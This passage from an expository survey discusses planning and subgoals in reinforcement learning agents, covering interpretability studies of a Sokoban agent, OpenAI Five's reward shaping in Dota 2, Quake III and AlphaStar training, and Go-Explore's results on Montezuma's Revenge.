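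The agent also benefited from the variety of its levels. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on 1,000 levels instead of 900,000 solved a smaller share even of their training levels. They attribute this to exploration, because a large collection provides a natural progression towards harder levels. The transformers in the chain task similarly depended on easy examples.

### Probing for future moves

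Good play does not prove that the agent plans, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the memory of a DRC that they had trained in a similar way. They probed for two concepts that describe what will happen at each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it will not enter the square again.
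- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it will not do so again.

The correct labels depend on the rest of the episode, so the researchers could assign them only after the agent had finished each level. They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square being labeled. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board.

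Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time without learning anything. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table averages their scores for the four directions and "never", giving each label equal weight:

| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
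|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the picture contains almost no information about the future. Comparing the two probe sizes is more informative. Including the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline's score but raises the scores of the probes that read the agent's memory by much less. The network therefore stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

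Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for all the squares on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They call this pattern the agent's plan. The plans often contain errors at first, especially in the agent's walking route, but the agent nearly always corrects them in later ticks.

### How a plan develops

Some routes grow forwards from a box, others grow backwards from a target, and several can grow during the same tick. Growing routes from both ends is called bidirectional search, and it is efficient because the two halves of a route can meet in the middle.

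The agent also revises its plans. In one level, it first plans to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would cut it off from another box. A few ticks later, it plans a longer route that leaves the corridor open. In another level, the agent at first plans to push two boxes to the same target. One of these boxes cannot reach any other target, and the agent soon picks a different target for the other box. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way round. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route. These examples come from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent behaves this way.

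Experiments that gave the agent extra time to think provide more systematic evidence. Guez and colleagues had found that forcing the agent to stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Bush and colleagues held it still for five steps, or 15 ticks, and found that the plan they decoded predicted its later actions more and more accurately over that time.

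They then built levels with a trap. The agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but this blocks a corridor with another box and target at the far end. To solve the level, the agent has to give up the immediate reward and push the first box aside. With corridors 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. It needed two extra steps to do so when the corridors were 10 squares long, and three when they were 14. This would be expected if the plan has to spread back from the end of the corridor before it can affect the first move.

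Plans and the benefit of thinking time also appear together during training. Bush and colleagues examined the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. The more accurately the probes could decode its plans, the more additional medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five extra steps to think. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation is only supporting evidence. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a DRC began to benefit from thinking time within its first 70 million training steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, presumably because the agent no longer needed extra time for those.

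### Replacing one plan with another

The interventions come close to the test with the key and the lamp, in which an experimenter replaces one intended aim with another. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of each square on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

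| Layer changed | Walking route, probe patterns | Walking route, random patterns | Box route, probe patterns | Box route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely between sets, but the probe patterns did better in every layer. The researchers had to keep applying the "never" patterns at each step, so part of the effect comes from continually blocking the short route. Without those patterns, the interventions worked less often, with a much larger drop for walking routes than for box routes.

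Another experiment used 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. Adding the pattern for entering the corridor, or for pushing the first box aside, enabled the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed. Disrupting a network seldom improves its play, so this is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes decode. Pushing the box aside, which earns no reward of its own, is the clearest implicit subgoal in the Sokoban studies.

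### Channels, kernels and blocked routes

These experiments show that the agent uses plans, but not how the network constructs them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a DRC trained for two billion steps with the same rewards, except for a larger penalty of 0.1 per step.

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers mapped across the whole board. The three layers have 96 channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them. They found 20 that show where boxes will move, each for a single direction, and 10 that do the same for the agent. Another 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. High activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square.

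To test whether these channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. The agent then solved 57.6% fewer medium-difficulty levels. It solved 10.5% fewer when they instead erased the other 37 channels, and 41.3% fewer when they erased 37 of the path channels chosen at random.

The network builds the plan with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and start short route segments beside them. Others extend a route by one square, either straight ahead or round a corner. The kernels for straight routes are stronger, so routes tend to turn only when something is in the way.

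The following board is a simplified illustration of the mechanism. The space outside the grid is solid wall.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Agent | | | |
| **B** | | Box | | |
| **C** | | | Wall | Wall |
| **D** | | | | Target |

1. **Start:** The network activates "box right" and "box down" at B2, where the box is. It also activates "box right" at D3, because a push from there would put a box on the target.
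2. **Extend:** One route grows right from B2 through B3 to B4 and turns down. Another grows down from B2 through C2. The route from the target grows backwards from D3 to D2.
3. **Prune:** Pushing a box down from B4 would send it into the wall at C4, where the network produces a negative activation. The extension kernels spread this back through B4 and B3, which weakens "box right" at B2.
4. **Connect and choose:** The route down from B2 meets the one from the target at D2. The channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, so "box down" wins at B2. The plan is now two pushes down and two to the right.
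5. **Act:** Other channels work out where the agent must stand for each push and select its next move. It steps right to A2, pushes the box down twice, walks round through C1 to D1, and pushes the box right twice.

Pruning therefore needs no separate procedure, because the kernels that extend a route also spread negative activation back along it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a larger board, where a route growing back from the target ran into a wall. When they made the negative activation at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall instead of turning back. They then looked for similar cases in 512 levels. In channels for moves more than about 10 steps ahead, reversing the negative activation kept the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases. The figure was only 48.9% in channels for nearer moves, where they point out that negative activations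 also have other functions, such as settling the competition between directions.

The network prefers short routes as a by-product of this process, because the two ends of a short route usually meet first. The researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each lacking its last two squares. The network chose the longer one, even though its training had penalised every step.

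Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. The evidence that it plans internally is strong. But it plans mainly to connect boxes with targets, which the designers rewarded directly, so the agent is weaker evidence that training creates new goals.

### Whether anything chooses among the boxes

A unit in a hierarchy must be long-lasting and reusable, and a route from one box to one target is both. The route can take many pushes, and the same kernels build such routes on boards the agent has never seen. Guez and colleagues found that the DRC, trained on levels with four boxes, had a success rate only 3.5% lower on levels with seven.

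The evidence for a higher-level choice is much weaker. The agent does match boxes to targets, since its plans change when two boxes are heading for the same target. But Taufeeque and colleagues explain the choice between routes by local competition at individual squares, and they found no component that compares whole routes and selects one.

The network also represents some information about order. When two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves it to a short-term channel. This prevents the two plans from interfering with each other, but it does not explain why one box goes first.

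Taufeeque and colleagues list that question among the things they cannot explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. So it does not need to finish one route before starting another. It might still have a higher level that switches between routes, or it might pick whichever planned push is convenient from where it stands. To find out which, researchers could look for activations that mark the box the agent is working on, change them to mark another box, and see whether the agent switches to that box and stays with it.

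The Sokoban agent therefore has implicit subgoals that last for many steps and affect its behaviour. The Leela studies did not show such subgoals in Leela, and neither Sokoban study shows a hierarchy.

### One architecture and one game

The DRC's design suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory has a place for every square, and a push changes only neighbouring squares, so a network that combines information from neighbours can easily learn to extend a route. The boxes and targets are also obvious places to start searching from each end. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the network solved only 74% of levels. They also found no benefit from thinking time in a network with ordinary memory.

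The result seems robust within this design. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs from different random starting points and found similar channels and extension kernels in all of them. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without memory, and preliminary probing results in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other networks and games may produce different algorithms.

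Bush and colleagues chose concepts that apply to single squares because both the game and the network are organised by square. An aim such as "clear the left side first" does not belong to any one square, so these probes could miss it even if it guided the agent's play.

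## OpenAI Five, Quake III and StarCraft II

The Sokoban agent had 120 steps to solve a level. A match in the video game Dota 2 takes about 20,000 steps, and each team sees only part of the map. If long tasks require hierarchy, Dota 2 should require it. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019 without any hierarchical method, but OpenAI rewarded the system for many things besides winning. Those extra rewards weaken the result as evidence that hierarchy is unnecessary, though people often cite it as proof. DeepMind's agents for the video games Quake III Arena and StarCraft II also had help beyond a win-or-lose reward, but of different kinds.

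### A long game without a hierarchical method

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Three lanes, defended by towers, connect the bases. Each side has a constant stream of weak soldiers, called creeps, that the players do not control. Heroes become stronger by collecting gold and experience, mostly from kills, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base.

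In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe a final system made of five copies of one network, each controlling one hero. The game runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes, and the network acts on every fourth frame. At each step it chooses from 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. It has a recurrent memory, but no part of it sets goals or selects longer courses of action, so its policy is flat. The network learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against earlier ones.

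In June 2018, when OpenAI Five had begun to beat amateur teams, OpenAI (2018) wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed such long tasks would need fundamental advances such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. After the system beat the champions, OpenAI (2019) said again that it had expected to need such methods, but that the fundamental improvement it needed turned out to be scale. Over ten months, the system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

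OpenAI Five beat the champions two games to none. In a later public trial it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of them before the end. The games allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes. These results are good evidence that a flat policy can play a very long game at the highest level. They do not show that a hierarchical policy would have learned more slowly, since OpenAI reported no such agent for comparison.

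### How far ahead the reward reached

OpenAI expresses the discount factor as a half-life, the delay after which a reward counts for half as much. OpenAI gradually lengthened the 2018 system's half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. Berner and colleagues give a slightly different measure for the final system, which corresponds to a half-life that rose from 42 seconds to almost ten minutes. The next table shows how much a win counts when it is 45 minutes away.

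| Training run | Half-life | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 system, at first | 46 seconds | 2.5 × 10^−18 |
| 2018 system, later | 5 minutes | 0.2% |
| Final 2019 system, at the end | 9.7 minutes | 4% |
| Test with only a win-or-lose reward | 42 minutes | 47% |

When the half-life was 46 seconds, the result of the game could not have affected how the agent played the opening, and it had little weight even at the longer half-lives. OpenAI also trained a second agent from scratch in two months. Its half-life never exceeded about four minutes, so a win 45 minutes away had a weight of less than 0.1%. This agent still won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. Both agents must have learned their early play largely from rewards that arrived sooner.

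The agent could still learn from fairly distant rewards. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a half-life of about two minutes and continued its training with longer half-lives. Its win rate rose with the half-life, up to the longest they tried. They conclude that training assigned credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes, or thousands of steps. This is a strong result for a flat policy, but 6 to 12 minutes is only part of a 45-minute game.

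### What OpenAI rewarded

In 2018, OpenAI described the reward as mostly the figures that human players use to judge how they are doing, such as net worth, kills, deaths and last hits. (A last hit is the blow that kills a creep and earns its gold.) The team wrote the reward at the start of the project, and Berner and colleagues report only minor tweaks after that. These are some of its entries in the final system:

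| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | The hero who gains them |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
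| Spending a minute in the wrong lane | −9 | The hero concerned |

Killing an enemy hero has a reward of −0.6, and a last hit has one of −0.16. The gold and experience from a kill already earn so much reward that the designers used these negative values to reduce the total, not to discourage kills.

Three adjustments follow. The system multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their reward late in the game. A barracks that falls after 30 minutes therefore earns 1.3 instead of 6. The system also subtracts the average reward of the opposing team. Finally, a setting called team spirit, τ, determines how much the heroes share:

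hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If τ is 0.3 and one hero earns a reward of 6 while its teammates earn nothing, that hero receives 4.56 and each teammate receives 0.36. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. A low value at the start makes it easier to learn which of a hero's own actions led to reward.

These rewards are explicit subgoals. OpenAI cited the agent's willingness to give up gold and gather its heroes to attack towers as a sign of long-term planning. That may be true, but the agent also earned a separate reward for destroying a tower.

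Reward shaping can change which policy is best. One way to avoid this is to give every state a score, Φ, and pay the agent for changes in the score:

extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Under this method, an agent that repeatedly picks up and drops a key gains nothing, because dropping the key cancels the reward for picking it up. Berner and colleagues based their reward loosely on this method, but say that its guarantee does not apply to their version. For example, a hero who spends or loses gold keeps the reward for gaining it.

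The team found a sign that the shaped reward did not fully match winning. While investigating a fault, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the modified network won about 55% of its games against the original. The shaped reward had barely changed, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training never found the improvement.

### Scripts and random variation

OpenAI also helped the agent to explore. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came. This earned a lot in the short term but gave up the gold in the other lanes. The designers therefore assigned each hero to certain lanes at the start of every training game and penalised it for leaving them before a randomly chosen time. When Berner and colleagues trained an agent without lane assignments, they found that the assignments had made little difference.

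Weak agents always lost to Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned to stay away. OpenAI therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health between zero and the full value in each training game, so that the agents sometimes met a version they could kill. This helped in the same way as the easy examples in the chain task. OpenAI also varied the heroes' starting strength and other properties. It reports that its earlier bot for one-on-one games began to beat humans after similar changes.

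Throughout, hand-written scripts chose which items to buy, which abilities to improve and which items to keep ready for use. They also controlled the courier, a unit that delivers items. During training the system altered the shopping lists at random, partly by inserting items that people often buy for the same hero. These insertions were its only use of data from human games. Berner and colleagues think that the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts, but it became superhuman with them still in place.

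### Training on wins alone

When OpenAI presented its one-against-one Dota 2 bot in August 2017, it was not obvious that a win-or-lose reward could work at all. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) assumed that the reward was shaped, and thought it barely possible that the bot had learned from wins and losses alone. The reward was indeed shaped, but OpenAI later tested a win-or-lose reward as well.

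OpenAI tested a one-against-one agent that it rewarded only for winning or losing. The agent learned about ten times more slowly than usual, and its progress levelled off somewhat midway through training. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a scale that estimates playing strength from results. OpenAI equates that rating with semi-professional play. Its best one-against-one bot, which had the shaped reward, reached 90. OpenAI did not report whether longer training would have closed the gap.

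Berner and colleagues repeated the test on a small scale in the full five-against-five game, with a discount that still gave the final result substantial weight at the start. The agent did better than they expected, reaching a TrueSkill rating of 155 on a scale where an agent playing at random scores 0 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. Ratings from the two forms of the game are not comparable. The win-only agent consistently beat a hand-written program that scores about 100 and can defeat beginners but not experienced amateurs. However, the agent needed far more experience than one trained with the shaped reward.

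The researchers noticed that this agent played the opening poorly but had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game. This would be expected if value spreads backwards from the result, as it did from the exit to the key in the four-state example. Decisions shortly before a win are the easiest to credit. The observation comes from watching games, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

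OpenAI also saw creep blocking emerge without its own reward. In this tactic, a player stands in front of their own creeps to slow them down, which moves the fighting to a more favourable place. OpenAI had used a dedicated reward to teach it to a one-against-one bot, but a two-against-two model later learned it without one. This is behavioural evidence that an agent can acquire a useful intermediate aim that nobody specified. OpenAI describes no change to the other rewards, so the model was not learning from wins alone.

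The two tests support the exploration claim more than the famous match does. In self-play, agents rewarded only for winning or losing, with no rewards for gold, kills or buildings, learned to play both forms of the game competently. But OpenAI presented no agent trained this way that could beat professional teams, and Berner and colleagues describe the additional rewards as important for successful training.

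### Predicting which building will fall

Berner and colleagues also asked whether an agent that attacks a tower has planned to do so, or is only dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. They trained small networks to make predictions from the agent's recurrent memory, without altering the agent. One network estimated the chance of winning, and others predicted whether each hero would soon help destroy each enemy building. The building predictions gave less weight to later events, on a scale of about two minutes.

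The researchers examined the predictions during the first game against the world champions. In several cases, all five heroes' networks correctly predicted that their heroes would join an attack. In a few others, the predictions left out one or two heroes, and the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere. Once, two heroes' predictions rose as they attacked a tower, then fell to zero after human opponents chased them away. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later.

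Berner and colleagues describe this as a change of plan, but a forecast would change in the same way. A hero beside a damaged tower is likely to help destroy it, whether or not it has a plan, and becomes less likely to do so when enemies arrive. The network also needs such forecasts to estimate future reward, because destroying a building earns a reward. Its value function makes that estimate from the same memory the predictors read, so the memory should contain information about which buildings will fall even if the agent has no plan to attack them.

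The experiment is weak evidence of an implicit subgoal for other reasons too. The researchers reported individual episodes from one game instead of accuracy over many games, and did not compare their predictors with ones trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. They also did not alter the memory to see whether the heroes would attack a different building. The Sokoban studies did all of this in some form. And even if the predictions reflect plans, the agent was planning something that OpenAI had rewarded directly.

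### Quake III and rewards selected by winning

In the Quake III experiments, DeepMind used wins to decide how much each subgoal should be worth. The agents played Capture the Flag, in which a team scores by taking the flag from the opposing base and carrying it to its own. Tagging opponents sends them back to base and makes them drop the flag if they are carrying it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agents were trained in teams of two on randomly generated maps. They saw only screen pixels and acted 15 times a second, or 4,500 times per game.

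The game already awards points for some events. Capturing a flag is worth 6 points, for example, and picking one up is worth 1. The researchers identified 13 events and let each agent have its own reward for each of them. An inner loop trains the agent to collect these rewards, and an outer loop changes the rewards according to who wins:

1. Thirty agents start with different reward sizes. The designers decide which events are good and which are bad, so capturing a flag always begins with a positive reward and being tagged with a negative one.
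2. The agents play with and against each other, usually in matches between agents of similar strength. Each learns by reinforcement learning from its own rewards.
3. From time to time, the system compares two agents using ratings based on their wins. If one is clearly weaker, it copies the stronger agent's network, rewards and training settings.
4. The system then changes some of the copied values at random. Each has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, so a reward of 1 for picking up the flag might become 0.8 or 1.2.
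5. The agent plays at least 1,000 more games before the next change, which gives the new rewards time to affect its behaviour.

Rewards that lead to wins therefore spread through the population. The outer loop's problem is much easier than training a network directly from wins, because it only has to adjust 13 rewards and a few training settings, and it can evaluate them over many games. The inner loop has to adjust the whole network, but it receives frequent rewards.

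The rewards changed during training. At first, the agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing a flag roughly doubled. Picking up the flag seems to have been a useful subgoal early on, but less important once the agents could do it reliably.

All 13 rewards are explicit subgoals. Winning determined their sizes, but people chose the events and the initial signs. Changes of 20% cannot reverse a reward's sign, so the signs stayed as people had set them. The system also could not add a new event, such as reaching the middle of the map. Only the outer loop learned from single bits of feedback about game outcomes, although Jaderberg and colleagues write that the agents did.

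### Removing parts of the Quake III system

The researchers also trained an agent by self-play with a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for a draw, but it learned nothing. The same kind of agent did learn when they added the standard Quake points to the reward, although its skill levelled off below that of strong human players.

The discount factor made it almost impossible for the win-or-lose reward to succeed in Quake. It was 0.99 per step, a half-life of 4.6 seconds, so at the start of a five-minute game the result had a weight of about 2 × 10^−20. OpenAI's five-against-five test used a half-life of 42 minutes, and its agent did learn. Early draws may also have contributed to the Quake failure, since two untrained teams are unlikely to capture any flags. The Quake result shows that the win signal failed with this discount, but not that Capture the Flag requires rewards for subgoals.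 The outer loop avoided the discounting problem because it compared the undiscounted results of whole games.

A further test measured what each part of the system added. Pairs of agents played a version without opponents, in which they only had to fetch flags on unfamiliar maps. None of the agents in the table had trained on this version:

| Rewards | Training partners | Network | Flags per match |
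|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Quake points | Copies of itself | Ordinary recurrent | 9 |
| Standard Quake points | Population of 30 | Ordinary recurrent | 14 |
| Evolved | Population of 30 | Ordinary recurrent | 23 |
| Evolved | Population of 30 | Two-speed recurrent | 37 |

Evolving the rewards raised the score from 14 flags, the same as the game's built-in scripted bots, to 23. The complete agent was also the strongest in the full game. In a tournament with 40 experienced players, teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. The agents had faster reactions and better aim, but they still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level.

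However, after six hours of practice, two professional game testers who could talk to each other worked out how to beat a pair of agents consistently on one fixed map. They studied the routes the agents usually took and avoided them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

### Two speeds and what the agents knew

The complete agent's network has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part updates at every step and produces a set of numbers from which the network chooses its action. The slow part updates once every 5 to 20 steps and predicts what these numbers will be until its next update. Training penalises the fast part for departing from the prediction, so it tends to depart only when new observations make that worthwhile. This encourages the agent to act consistently over several steps.

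Jaderberg and colleagues call this design a temporal hierarchy, but its slow part does not choose among options such as "fetch the flag" and "defend the base". The slow part updates at least every 1.3 seconds, although its memory can last longer. The researchers also distinguish their design from agents with explicit hierarchical goals or skills. The gain from 23 flags to 37 is therefore evidence for using two timescales in a network, and the complete agent's external memory may explain part of that gain.

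To study behaviour, the researchers automatically sorted two-second clips of play into 32 groups. One group showed players waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, a tactic that humans also use. Among the agents, only those with the two-speed network did this. Waiting is not one of the 13 rewarded events, so these agents seem to have learned it as a subgoal that leads to one. Another behaviour, following a teammate who carries the flag, became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.

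The researchers then used linear probes to read the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions from the agent's recurrent memory, each at five moments from the recent past to the near future. A probe's score was how often it ranked a true case above a false one, so guessing would score 50%. Probes for whether both flags were away from their bases scored 91% on the complete agent and 70% on the self-play agent trained on Quake points. Some single neurons also tracked facts about the game, such as whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag.

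The agents therefore learned far more about the game than their rewards specified, but most of these questions concern the state of play. The question closest to a subgoal was whether the agent would soon be in the opponents' base. A probe can predict this from the agent's position and direction of movement, much as OpenAI's predictors could predict that a tower would fall. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the agent's memory represented the past particularly well, but they did not try to redirect an agent to the other base by changing that memory. The probes are good evidence that the agents knew these facts about the game, but only weak evidence that they had implicit subgoals.

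### AlphaStar and human games

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players build an economy and an army, then fight. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). Beyond the win-or-lose reward, it had help mainly from games played by people.

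AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, without any reinforcement learning. In January, DeepMind (2019) reported that this first network had already learned the basic strategies of human players. It won 95% of its games against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a human in the gold league. In October, DeepMind (2019) explained that the later version's main phase of training, the league, started only with agents that had learned from human examples.

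In the league, many agents train against each other, and some specialise in beating particular groups of opponents. Berner and colleagues, comparing AlphaStar with their own OpenAI Five, explain that AlphaStar also received statistics from human games during this training, which helped it decide things like the order in which to construct buildings. OpenAI Five left comparable decisions, such as buying items, to scripts. During training, AlphaStar's value function also received information about the game that was hidden from the player.

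Imitation solves much of the exploration problem before reinforcement learning begins. An agent acting at random in StarCraft II would hardly ever build a working economy and then an effective army. By copying people, an agent visits many of the states that good players visit, so it starts with much of the coverage that the theorems require. It also learns the order and structure of human games, so if AlphaStar gathers resources, builds a particular kind of army and then attacks, it may have learned these stages from people instead of from winning.

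AlphaStar is therefore weak evidence that subgoals emerge from a win-or-lose reward, because any subgoals it has could have come from the human recordings. For the exploration claim, it shows that an agent can do without designer-written rewards for every stage of a long game if it has human examples of those stages.

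## Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

AlphaStar imitated human games before it began to learn from winning, so it never had to find its first success alone. An agent without human examples has to learn something useful before it first succeeds. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is the best-known test of this problem. By contrast, a simulated robot arm was given the target state from the start, and it learned to place objects without any reward.

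### Why random play earns no points

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple full of traps. In the first room, the agent has to travel a long way to a key, which earns a small reward, and then find and open a door, which earns more (Xing, 2019, *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*). The way to the key leads down a ladder, across a rope, past a rolling skull and up another ladder. A long fall or a touch from the skull costs a life. An agent pressing buttons at random has much the same problem here as at the combination lock, because one mistake can undo a long run of correct actions.

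However, the game gives points for keys, doors and treasures instead of a single reward at the end, so taking a key is an explicit subgoal that its designers supplied. The game is hard because these rewards are so far apart.

Searching ahead with a copy of the game does not solve the problem either. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that UCT, a standard tree search related to AlphaZero's, scores 0. In this game, short simulations almost never reach a reward. Another planner, which looks further ahead but considers fewer alternatives, scores 5,600.

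### From zero to more than a million points

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) presented the deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. The deep Q-network played many Atari games well but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. It explored with ε-greedy, so it depended on random actions to find the first key.

Researchers then tried novelty bonuses, extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues (2018) trained one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The predictions improve for screens the agent sees often, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen and earns a bonus. This agent averaged about 8,000 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The bonus rewards the agent for reaching new areas without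 anyone having to specify which areas matter.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that agents using earlier methods could lose track of a promising area before they had finished exploring it. They could also fail to get back there, because they kept taking exploratory actions on the way. For example, if the journey takes 100 precise actions and the agent acts at random 5% of the time, only 0.6% of its attempts will be free of random actions.

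Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of the states it has visited and groups similar states into cells. In the basic version, two screens belong to the same cell if they look the same after the program has shrunk them and reduced the number of shades of grey. The program repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring the more promising ones.
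2. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the game, without playing.
3. Take up to 100 random actions from there, usually repeating the previous action so that the player keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, with the actions that led to them. If the program has found a better route to a known cell, replace the old one.

Afterwards, a network learns to play from the best recorded routes. It starts practising near the end of a route and then moves to earlier and earlier starting points, which gives it easy examples like those in the chain task. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the finished network with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so a memorised sequence of button presses would fail.

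| Method | Average score | Knowledge of the game | Return to earlier states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 0 | None | None |
| Random network distillation | About 8,000 | None | None |
| Best result before Go-Explore, with sticky actions | 11,618 | – | – |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | None | Restores saved states |
| Go-Explore with a return policy | 97,728 | Yes | Plays its way back |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | Yes | Restores saved states |

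The cells are explicit waypoints, since a dedicated part of the system stores them and chooses among them. In the versions that restore saved states, the waypoints only help collect data, and the finished network plays with a flat policy. The version with a return policy is hierarchical because the system selects a destination from the archive, and a single network learns to reach it through the cells on the best known route. This network can reuse what it has learned about crossing an obstacle to reach many different cells. Exploring with this network found more than four times as many new cells as taking random actions.

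Human knowledge made a large difference to the scores. For the highest score, the designers defined cells by the level, the room, the player's position and the keys the player held. When choosing where to return, the program also favoured the cell with the most keys at each location. The designers had therefore built the importance of keys into the program, in addition to the points the game awards for them.

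Go-Explore's best average score already exceeds the human record of 1.2 million points, even though a limit on the length of each game lowers it. Without the limit, one agent frequently scored over 40 million. We therefore now learn little about exploration from higher scores, and more from comparing how much help each method needs, such as saved states or knowledge of the game.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a task with a true end-only reward. A simulated robot arm received a reward only when it put an object on the correct shelf, and in some versions it first had to open a latched door. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a novelty bonus, even though it had the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore needed to explore the task. Go-Explore found routes to all the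 shelves, and the networks trained on these routes succeeded in 99% of trials. Although the reward included no subgoals, the archive again reflected human ideas about which intermediate states matter, because the designers had defined the cells by the gripper's position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, and the positions of the door and latch.

### Bottlenecks that earn nothing

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent gets points for taking a key. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies tasks with a necessary step that earns nothing. It represents a task as a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows to the next state. A cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no route from the start to the goal. The paper defines a bottleneck as a minimum cut, meaning one with the fewest possible arrows. If two rooms are connected by a single one-way door, the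 arrow through the door is a bottleneck. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its arrows earns more than the task's ordinary reward, which is usually zero.

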